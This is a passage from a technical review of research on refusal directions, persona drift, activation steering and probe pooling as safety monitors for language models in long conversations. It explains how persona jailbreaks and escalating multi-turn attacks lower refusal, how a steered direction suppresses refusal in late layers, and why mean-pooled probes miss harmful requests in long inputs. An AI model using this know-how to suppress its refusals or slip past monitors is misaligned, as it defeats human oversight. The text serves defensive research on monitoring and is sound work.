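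On Llama-3.1-8B, this detector flagged 93.0% of 200 harmful prompts presented alone. After one harmless exchange on a related topic, it flagged 89.5%, or seven fewer prompts, six of them from one of the two test sets. This is mildly reassuring about the threshold, but one earlier exchange is far fewer than forty turns. The comparison also contained no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the false positive rate or the ranking changed.

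Kwon and colleagues also tested several cut-offs on single prompts, which indicates how much drift in the scores the monitor could tolerate. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 has the same effect as lowering every score by 0.1, and on Qwen2.5-7B it reduced the share of harmful prompts flagged from 80.6% to 59.3%. Lowering the cut-off to −0.1, which is equivalent to raising every score by 0.1, caused many more false alarms. The share of flagged prompts that were actually harmful fell from 98.9% to 41.1%. Llama was less sensitive, but its accuracy still fell from 89.5% to 74.4% with the lower cut-off. A context that shifted the average cosine similarity by only 0.1 could therefore make the monitor unreliable, even if the ranking of prompts stayed the same.

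Scores can fall much further in adversarial conversations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, found that the last-layer score along a fixed refusal direction in Llama-3-8B fell from 2.35 for a direct harmful request to 0.13, 0.08 and −0.008 over the first three turns of escalating conversations. About 94% of this fall had happened by the first turn, whose wording also differed from that of the direct request, so the result is poor evidence that additional turns gradually weaken refusal.

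These conversations were meant to lead to compliance, so the fall doesn't show that the direction had stopped working either. Checking the ranking would require comparing turns that the model refuses with turns that it answers at increasing depth, which neither study did. Husieva and Alvarez came closest, but their AUROC for the outcome direction is based on whether the whole attack succeeded.

Even if the refusal direction is stable, a low refusal score does not reliably indicate harmful compliance. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing also score low, because the model has no reason to refuse them. A monitor also needs a harmfulness signal to find harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

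### Recognising harm without refusing

Late in a conversation, a model could still represent a request as harmful but need a stronger harmfulness signal before it refuses. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* describes such a change between ordinary chat and tool use. Researchers could adapt its design to study the effect of turn number, because it keeps the requests the same and fits harmfulness and refusal directions separately in each setting. They could then compare refusal rates at turn one and turn forty for requests with equal harmfulness scores. If the rate were lower at turn forty, the problem would be how the model acts on harmfulness, not whether it detects it.

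To fit refusal directions, the researchers in the tool study contrasted harmful requests that the model refused with ones that it carried out, and they left out a direction if either outcome was too rare. A study with filler turns would need borderline requests to get enough of both outcomes, because many models refuse nearly every explicit harmful request even after tens of thousands of tokens.

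None of the experiments on escalating conversations added or removed a refusal direction at different turns to test its causal effect. The tool study did test this effect in chat and during tool use, using directional ablation with an adjustable strength that can go beyond removing the whole component along the refusal direction. Ablation stopped refusals at lower strengths during tool use than in chat. Its effect can therefore change with the setting even when the request is the same, and the strength needed to stop a refusal may differ between turn one and turn forty.

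## Drift away from the assistant persona and its effect on refusal

A model's refusals may also depend on the character it is playing. Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful and harmless assistant, but the models first learn from text by many kinds of writers and can also answer as other characters, such as a pirate. A long conversation can draw a model out of the assistant character even if nobody asks for role-play. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in hidden states.

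### Computing the Assistant Axis

The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up a list of 275 roles, ranging from consultant and editor to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model picked out the replies that stayed fully in character. Averaging the hidden states over all the tokens of those replies gave one vector per role, $\bar h_r$. The researchers also averaged replies to the same questions from the model acting normally, $\bar h_{\text{default}}$. With $R$ roles, the Assistant Axis is

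$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

The higher a hidden state scores along $v$, the more it resembles the default assistant rather than the average role. Like the refusal direction, $v$ is a difference in means, but it is computed from the tokens of the reply, whereas the refusal direction usually comes from the template tokens before it.

Lu and colleagues also found the direction along which the role vectors differ most. It ran from roles such as ghost and bard to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model. Personas inside these models therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

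Steering along the axis also changes behaviour. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

### Conversations that move the model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play the user, without telling them to attempt a jailbreak. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects and tracked the average position of the replies along the axis. The tested models stayed near their default when helping with code, and mostly did when helping with writing. They drifted much further when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model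 played the user.

The model's position depends largely on the user's latest message, so the drift doesn't simply build up with length. The researchers turned each user message into an embedding (a vector that summarises its meaning) and used it to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Technical questions and requests for checklists kept the model near its default, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away. The average curves may therefore fall mainly because users' messages become more personal or more probing. But those messages depend on what came before, so the history still matters indirectly.

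A model can also drift back toward the assistant persona. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and its position started far from the assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to the normal range. In half of the runs, Qwen then refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

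The assistant persona may be less stable in coding sessions than these results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents. They interrupted copies of the sessions at various points to ask unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner. With one long session as context, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after meaningless filler of the same length. The drop often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards.

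Lu and colleagues read hidden states while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues scored the wording of the model's answers about itself. A model could therefore stay close to its default persona while debugging and still answer a question about itself more freely than it would in a new chat.

### Position on the axis and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant end predicts harmful replies. They combined each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns. After each opening they asked 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and recorded how many received harmful answers. The position of the first reply correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers, at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. When the first reply was far from that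 end, the rate depended heavily on the character. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

A low position therefore indicates that the model has left its usual character, but not that the new character is dangerous. A monitor that flagged every low position would also flag a model playing an angel, and much other harmless fiction. The correlation comes from explicit role prompts, so it may not hold for a model that drifted during a conversation about grief.

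In these experiments, jailbreaks that assign a persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies considerably but raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer, so a refusal probe could miss most of the improvement. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

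### Activation capping

Constant steering pushes every hidden state, including those that need no correction. Activation capping changes only the hidden states whose position along the axis is below a chosen limit $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

$v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the hidden state's score along it. Although the operation is called a cap, here it raises scores below $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves higher scores unchanged. For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $\tau = 1.5$. The hidden state $(3, 2, 5)$ scores 3.4, which is above $\tau$, so the min term is 0 and nothing changes. The hidden state $(1, -1, 6)$ scores −0.2, so the min term is −1.7. Subtracting $-1.7v$ gives $(2.02, 0.36, 6)$, which scores exactly 1.5.

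Lu and colleagues tried four limits and many ranges of layers. The best limit was the 25th percentile of scores in a large set of replies, some in the default character and some in other roles. They applied it at every token, and it worked best in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. With these settings, harmful replies to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Performance did not fall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

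A 60% reduction still leaves many failures, since jailbreaks that succeeded 80% of the time would still succeed 32% of the time. The researchers also chose the settings using results on these same kinds of test, so the results probably overstate the method's benefit a little. The chosen limit was close to the average score of a default reply. If default scores are spread evenly around that average, capping alters about half of them, which is more than I would expect from a method described as an emergency brake. The ability tests indicate that capping does little damage, but none of them involved a long conversation.

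The limit may not transfer between settings either. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili, although two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89 with each other. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary replies scored below the limit set on English, so an English cap would change the model's activations even when it hadn't drifted. A cap set on short exchanges could do the same at turn forty if the context lowers the scores of ordinary replies.

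A developer can also correct drift without changing the hidden states directly. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected answer format. This restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all the models they measured. Their placebo tests suggest that the exchange works as a general reset of the model's manner, so the reminder of identity may not be what causes the effect.

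### A persona direction that stops refusal

The model's persona might influence refusal by weakening the refusal signal or by changing how later layers respond to it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li use Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to argue for the second mechanism.

They computed a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting two sets of system prompts. One set told the model to be an unrestricted expert who answers everything in full, and the other told it to be evasive. They added this direction at layer 20 while the model answered 313 harmful requests. In further runs they also added the refusal direction at various layers, or removed each hidden state's component along the persona direction.

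| Intervention | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona push at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Push, with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Push, with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Push, with refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Push, with persona component removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Push, with persona component removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
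| Push, with persona component removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Push, with persona component removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Push, with a random component removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal but that the persona blocks its expression in late layers. They rely most on the removal tests, and especially on the near-complete recovery at layer 20. That recovery is less informative than it looks, because layer 20 is where they added the push. If $\hat v$ is the persona direction with length 1 and $a$ is the size of the push, adding it and then removing the component gives

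$$(h + a\hat v) - \hat v\,\hat v^{\top}(h + a\hat v) = h - \hat v\,\hat v^{\top}h$$

The push cancels completely, so the model should behave almost as if nobody had steered it. Removal at layer 18 can't undo the push, which comes later. The informative results are from layers 22 and 24. At layer 22, removing this component still restored most refusals in Llama, while removing a random one restored none. At layer 24, the same removal restored only about half, presumably because the layers in between had already acted on the push.

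The effects of adding the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Adding it at layer 14 did not restore refusal, but the replies contained almost no usable harmful information, so the addition may have disrupted the model in some other way. In Llama, it undid part of the recovery from removing the persona component at layer 22, cutting refusals from 85.9% to 31.9%. Zhong and Li acknowledge this problem, so they base their claim on the removals.

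Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful replies. When the researchers pushed Llama away from the assistant persona, 56% of its replies to harmful requests were neither refusals nor harmful by their measures. Many of these replies were probably incoherent or off topic, though the model answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently.

### Less refusal with the same refusal direction

This experiment shows that a model's refusal rate can fall sharply while a refusal probe's score stays the same. Each layer computes from the one before, so a push at layer 20 can't change the hidden states in earlier layers while the model reads the prompt. A probe at layer 14, on the last template token, must therefore give a request the same score with or without the push. Yet Llama refused 97.4% of the requests without the push and 1.6% with it.

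Refitting the direction at layer 20 would not reveal the change either, because the push shifts harmful and harmless prompts equally and so leaves their geometry and ranking at that layer the same. The change is in how much refusal signal the later layers must receive before the model refuses.

The threshold at layer 20 could shift, because the persona and refusal directions aren't quite perpendicular. Their cosine similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li take these low values to show that the push doesn't work by cancelling the refusal signal directly. But a push of length 15 with a cosine similarity of −0.18 would still lower the refusal component by 2.7, which could matter if that component differs by only 3 or 4 between harmful and harmless requests. They did not report how much the component fell. They could settle the question by repeating the experiment with only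 the part of the persona vector that is perpendicular to refusal.

"Persona" may also be a misleading name for the direction, because some of the evasive system prompts explicitly told the model to refuse, and one of the compliant prompts told it not to replace answers with refusals. The direction may therefore partly represent an instruction about refusing, which would make its effect on refusal much less surprising.

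### Gradual and sudden change

Drift could weaken refusal a little at every turn or leave it intact until it suddenly fails. A monitor is more likely to give warning in the first case. The average curves from Lu and colleagues suggest gradual drift in therapy and philosophy conversations, as does earlier work. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the system prompt received less attention as the conversation grew.

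A student's exploratory experiment with Llama-3.1-70B found a more abrupt change. In 14 of the 26 conversations, the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't". The other 12 put adversarial pressure on safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 conversations, and in 20 of these it seemed to do so all at once, most often around turn 10. The student recorded hidden states only every five turns, so the timing of any internal change is uncertain by several turns.

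The sample is too small to support much. All 12 safety conversations failed, as did nine of the 14 about contractions. Two layers predicted failure with 85.7% accuracy, consistent with 12 correct out of 14, but always predicting failure would get nine right. The early-warning accuracy at turn 5 was 71.4%, consistent with ten out of 14, only one more than always predicting failure. The student also found that a direction separating obedient from disobedient hidden states in the contraction task responded to safety failures. However, the disobedient states tend to come from later turns, so this direction may partly measure the length of the conversation.

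A rule against contractions is also very different from refusal. The rule is arbitrary, applies to every sentence, and goes against the model's normal style, whereas developers train models extensively to refuse harmful requests. A model that starts using contractions again at turn 10 may well still refuse harmful requests at turn 100.

A gradual decline in the average across conversations can come from abrupt drops in individual ones. For example, ten of 100 conversations might drop at each turn from 3 to 12. A gradual internal change can also produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose the refusal component starts at 3 and falls by 0.2 a turn, and the model refuses whenever it is above 1.5. The model then refuses for seven turns and stops at the eighth. Distinguishing these cases would require the hidden-state curve of each conversation, aligned on the turn where behaviour changed.

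A third possibility is that conversations move towards an attractor, a state they tend to settle into wherever they started. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Different models' conversations began alike but gradually separated, until each model's replies occupied their own region. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, as did runs in which the models had no side to defend. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, drifted into mutual gratitude and near-wordless spirituality in about 90% of conversations.

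These regions are in the embeddings of the text, not in the models' hidden states, and the debates contained no requests that called for refusal. Two copies of one model can also reinforce each other's habits, whereas a human user may change the subject. Qwen's recovery from the insider-trading role suggests that a few practical questions can bring a model back to the assistant persona.

### What is still unproven

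The two main findings do not establish that long conversations, by moving a model away from the assistant persona, lead to a new persona that blocks refusal in late layers. The direction that suppressed refusal in Zhong and Li's experiment is different from the one along which models drift. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was about 0.1 in both models, and because the sign is positive, the push moved the models very slightly *towards* the assistant end. Zhong and Li also used only single requests, and nobody has shown that an ordinary conversation produces a comparable push.

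The best evidence that drift itself causes harm comes from the conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with capping. Without the cap, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions, and Llama endorsed another's suicidal thoughts. With it, both gave safer replies to the same messages. But these failures built up gradually, without an explicit harmful request that the model could refuse. They show that the persona affects how safely a model replies, but not that a drifted model would agree to a request such as explaining how to make a weapon.

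Drift might also reduce refusal by lowering the score along the refusal direction. That score fell almost to zero in the escalating conversations that Li and colleagues studied in 2026. If natural drift has the same effect, a refusal probe would detect the change, which it fails to do under a late-layer push.

An experiment could separate the two routes by inserting the same harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one, at several turns of therapy-like conversations and equally long coding conversations. If refusals fell only in the therapy-like conversations while the refusal component in the middle layers stayed high, the blocking would have to happen in later layers, and removing the compliant-persona component there should restore refusals. If the refusal component fell along with refusals, the conversation would have weakened the signal before any late-layer persona could block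 it.

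## How steering vectors behave late in a conversation

Developers who add a refusal vector to a model's hidden states usually choose its strength using short prompts and then keep it fixed. Forty turns into a conversation, that strength could be too low because much of the context now favours compliance, or too high because the vector has also been added at thousands of earlier tokens. There is evidence for both failures, though most of it concerns behaviours other than refusal.

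### Context and steering in one equation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples in the context and steering vectors as two ways of changing the same quantity. That quantity is the log-odds of a behaviour, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ for a probability $p$, the same formula as in the refusal metric. After $N$ examples of the behaviour, with a steering vector of strength $m$, their equation for the log-odds is

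$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the baseline without examples or steering, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly evidence builds up, and each example adds less than the one before.

The equation follows Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Here the examples in the context are the evidence, and steering changes the prior log-odds. This assumes that the log-odds vary linearly along some direction in the hidden states, so that moving a hidden state a given distance along that direction adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains.

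To test this, the researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered questions as a particular persona would. They then asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The five personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. For each persona, they fitted the four constants to results from 25 different example counts and 29 steering strengths. The equation's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average. The correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B.

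As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the log-odds of an unwanted behaviour are $-4 + 0.5\sqrt{N}$, and a steering vector subtracts 2.

| Examples in context | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 50% | 12% |
| 144 | 88% | 50% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 98% |

The push delays the tipping point from 64 examples to 144 but doesn't prevent it. It subtracts 2 from the log-odds in every row but changes behaviour substantially only near the tipping point. Keeping the probability below 50% would take a push of more than 6 at 400 examples and more than 16 at 1,600. Real steering vectors can't be strengthened indefinitely. When Bigelow and colleagues made the push very large, the model's answers moved towards 50/50, even with many examples in the context.

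The strong fit doesn't show that the equation holds for long conversations. The researchers held out steering strengths, not context lengths, so they did not test predictions beyond 128 examples. $N$ also counts examples of one behaviour rather than tokens, and in this account neutral filler would add no evidence. The equation also assumes that $a$ stays constant, but $a$ would have had to change sign after the chakras conversation, when steering towards "Yes" made Gemma output "No" more often.

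An exploratory test in the same paper compared steering vectors computed with and without examples in the context. Adding a single example suddenly lowered the cosine similarity with the original vector. But the new vectors, scaled to the original's length, steered the model less effectively than the original did, so low cosine similarity was again a poor reason to replace a working vector.

### Steering for twenty turns

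In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B to work a concept, such as islands or pharmaceutical terms, into every reply of a 20-turn conversation. They ran 30 conversations per method and tuned each method on the first turn only. A judge model rated the replies from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

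| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

CAA adds a difference-in-means vector, as in the refusal experiments by Arditi and colleagues. With CAA, the concept appeared about as often at the end of the conversation as at the start, but the replies fell into repetitive loops. The length of the conversation alone can't explain the loops, because the unsteered model stayed fluent. With the system prompt, the replies also stayed fluent, but the concept appeared less often.

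These results may understate how well CAA can perform. Only 65% of its replies were fluent at the start, so the steering strength was probably already close to the highest usable level, and weaker steering might have lasted longer.

CCS, the method that Xenos and colleagues propose, adds its vector in the same way as CAA, but first filters out directions along which texts about other concepts also vary. Without this filtering, a difference of means can pick up the topic or style of the examples, and steering then adds that to every token too. In a separate test where about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics, the unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic group, compared with 0.07 for the filtered one. A refusal vector computed from carelessly matched prompts could have the same flaw, which would do more damage over a long conversation.

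### Edits stored in keys and values

Steering can build up because later tokens reuse stored keys and values. Adding a steering vector to a token's hidden state at one layer changes the keys and values that later layers compute for that token. A token generated ten turns later attends to these altered keys and values and is also steered itself. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains that the effect can therefore grow both through the layers and from one token to the next. The paper's method instead edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and does not steer later tokens directly.

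Attention can add much more to the effect of steering when a larger share of tokens is steered. Suppose steering adds 4 to a token's component along some direction, and attention in each of the next ten layers adds a tenth of the average component among the tokens it reads. If every token is steered, the component grows to $4 \times 1.1^{10}$, or about 10.4, so attention has added 6.4. If only 4% of tokens are steered, the average starts at 0.16 and attention adds about 0.26.

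The number of turns doesn't appear in this calculation. Attention takes a weighted average, so once nearly all the tokens carry the push, adding more changes little. Something else probably contributes when replies keep getting worse over 20 turns. The text itself is a likely cause, because a model whose earlier replies contain repeated phrases tends to repeat them. In the equation above, each steered reply becomes another example. Xenos and colleagues kept both the text and the edited keys and values, so their results can't separate the two effects.

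Measurements in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) only partly support the idea that edits build up. The paper reports the greatest steering strength that a Gemma model and a Llama model could tolerate before their text broke down. The limit was 3 for steering every token in the prompt and the reply, and 5 for steering every prompt token. It was much higher, at 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama, for steering either the last prompt token alone or every token of the reply. Steering the whole prompt therefore did much more harm than edits that accumulated over one reply. In a conversation, however, earlier replies become part of the prompt for the next one.

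### Fifty paragraphs of reasoning

In one test, the effect of steering stayed about the same throughout long answers. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B away from doubting its own work by adding a vector at each paragraph break. The model often expresses such doubt in paragraphs that begin with words such as "Wait". On 120 mathematics questions, steering reduced the share of paragraphs expressing doubt from 42% to 0.4% in the sixth to tenth paragraphs, and from 47% to 0% in the 31st to 50th. A random vector of the same length, added in the same places, made little difference.

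Vitenko also measured the effect of the stored edits directly. The model processed the same 789 steered answers twice, once with steering and once without, so differences in the text could not affect the comparison. Immediately after a steered paragraph break, the typical token's probability differed between the two runs by a factor of 793. Elsewhere, where only the stored keys and values could have an effect, 99.1% of the probability ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

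Vitenko suggests that the edits may not accumulate because paragraph breaks make up only 3–5% of the tokens, which agrees with the calculation above. The result therefore reduces concern about occasional steering but provides little evidence about steering at every token. *VERS* cites a 2026 study by Kang and colleagues in which steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

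The steering effect could also have faded somewhat without clearly showing in the doubt figures, because the steering was strong enough to remove almost all detectable doubt. If it lowered the log-odds of doubt by 5 early in an answer and by only 4 later, then with an unsteered rate of 42%, the steered rate would rise only from 0.5% to 1.3%. The count also included only English doubt words, and on harder competition problems the same steering strength made the model switch into Chinese in 37% of its answers.

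### Steering only when it is needed

Methods that move a hidden state to a set level, such as activation capping, avoid some of the build-up because a token already at that level gets no further push. Directional ablation also can't accumulate along the direction it removes, because it resets that component to zero at every token and layer.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared a fixed push with two conditional methods over several turns. One of the conditional methods uses a boundary $m$ and a target $s$. If $\hat v$ is the steering direction with length 1 and $\rho$ is the hidden state's component along it, then

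$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

and the hidden state otherwise stays as it is. With a boundary of 1 and a target of 3, a token at −0.5 moves to 3 and a token at 1.2 doesn't move. A fixed push of 3.5 would move them to 3 and 4.7.

The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty over five turns or compassion over ten. All three methods restored both traits for the whole conversation. The fixed push caused the most repetition and also made replies less coherent in the compassion conversations, while replies stayed coherent with the conditional methods.

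Conditional steering still depends on an accurate boundary. On Llama, ordinary text often scored near or below the boundary, so one of the honesty methods steered tokens that needed no correction, which reduced performance on general tests. As with activation capping, a long conversation that lowered every score could cause the same problem.

Another option is to weaken the push as the reply gets longer. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) reports that this makes replies less repetitive than constant steering does. Kwon and colleagues use such a schedule for refusal. After $i$ tokens of a reply with a maximum length of $T$, the strength of their refusal vector is

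$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

The refusal vector falls to half strength a quarter of the way through the maximum length, while a second vector, which favours safe alternatives, gets stronger. This schedule suits refusal because the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses. But the schedule has to restart with each reply. Otherwise, the refusal vector would be weak by the time a harmful request arrived at turn forty.

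### Steering refusal over several turns

None of the 20-turn, long-answer or honesty and compassion tests steered refusal, but *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested refusal steering in multi-turn conversations. Steering with a difference-in-means refusal vector defended reasonably well against attacks that try many versions of a single prompt, but poorly against the escalating conversations of Crescendo and ActorAttack. An instruction in the system prompt had the same weakness. The paper's best trained intervention raised the defence's success rate on these multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points over the undefended model. One version of the trained interventions acts on hidden states, along directions perpendicular to the simple refusal directions. Steering can therefore help in escalating conversations, but the usual refusal vector may be a poor choice.

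The additive equation could explain the failure, because an escalating conversation keeps adding evidence for compliance while the refusal vector adds a constant amount toward refusal. But the vector itself could also have less effect in later turns, and an overall success rate can't distinguish these explanations.

*Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) compares several steering defences on X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks. The most successful one re-evaluates the model's state at every step of the reply. The researchers attribute the defence's success to this re-evaluation, though the defences also differ in other ways.

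*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, a chain of thought that the model has already written partly counteracts steering on refusal, unless the model rewrites it under steering. Earlier turns of a conversation are also already written, so they may similarly weaken a refusal vector that is switched on only when trouble appears.

To find out whether the vector weakens, researchers would need to try several steering strengths at each turn they test. Suppose strengths of 0, 1 and 2 give log-odds of refusal of −1, 0 and 1 in the first turn. If the same strengths give −3, −2 and −1 at turn forty, the vector works as well as before, but the model is less likely to refuse without steering, so reaching 50% refusal now takes a strength of 3. If they give −3, −2.8 and −2.6, the vector has lost most of its effect, and reaching 50% would take a strength of 15, though the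 text would probably become unusable before then.

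## How probes combine token scores over a long input

A linear probe gives every token its own score, so an input of 900,000 tokens produces 900,000 scores. To classify the whole input, a monitor must combine these scores into a single number and compare it with a threshold. Researchers call the combining step pooling or aggregation. On a very long input, the pooling method can determine whether the monitor catches nearly every harmful request or almost none.

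Pooling happens after the model has computed its hidden states, so it can make a monitor miss a harmful request in a long input even if attention inside the model has not been diluted.

### Formulas for combining the scores

Let $s_j$ be the probe's score for token $j$ in an input of $n$ tokens. The simplest method takes the mean:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

An exponential moving average (EMA) mixes each new score into a running value, and the monitor uses the highest value reached:

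$$m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0, \qquad \text{result} = \max_j m_j$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed this for probes that detect requests about biological weapons. They trained the probe on means and used the moving average only at inference, because the dangerous part of a long input may be a very small fraction of the text. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the latest token supplies half of the running value, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The average therefore depends mostly on the last few tokens.

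An attention-weighted probe learns a second score, $g_j$, for how much each token should count:

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{g_j} s_j}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

A transformer's attention heads use the same softmax, but this one is part of the probe. A related method, the softmax probe, weights each token by its own harmfulness score instead of a separate score.

The maximum, $\max_j s_j$, uses only the highest-scoring token. The rolling-window method uses the highest average over any $k$ consecutive tokens:

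$$\max_{t}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} s_j$$

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced the softmax and rolling-window methods for these probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also averages token scores over a sliding window, so that a spuriously high score on one token can't cause a whole exchange to be flagged. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a version that replaces the final maximum with a softmax-weighted average of the windows.

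A probe can also avoid pooling by reading a single token. Cunningham and colleagues appended a question about whether the input contains harmful biological information and probed the last token of that question. This worked about as well as the moving average in their tests. But it relies on the model's attention to gather the evidence, and that attention can become diluted in a long input.

### One hundred harmful tokens

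Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +6, and every other token in the input scores −1. The mean is then

$$\frac{600 - (n - 100)}{n} = \frac{700 - n}{n}$$

It turns negative above 700 tokens. The table compares the methods at four lengths. For the attention-weighted probe, we assume that $g_j$ is 4 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. The rolling window covers ten tokens. The last column shows an entirely benign input in which one stray token scores +6 and has a $g_j$ of 4.

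| Method | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens | Benign, 900,000 tokens, one stray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | −0.65 | −0.97 | −0.999 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted | 5.9 | 4.2 | 0.5 | −0.96 | −1.0 |
| EMA | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rolling window | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −0.3 |

Lowering the threshold would not fix the mean. At 900,000 tokens, the input with the harmful request scores only 0.0008 higher than one in which every token scores −1. Ordinary differences between texts would be far larger, so the mean would not reliably rank harmful inputs above harmless ones.

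Attention weighting delays the problem, since the result stays positive up to about 33,000 tokens. To keep it positive at 900,000, the harmful tokens would need a $g_j$ of more than 7.3. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a formula for updating the attention-weighted average $A_n$ as each token arrives:

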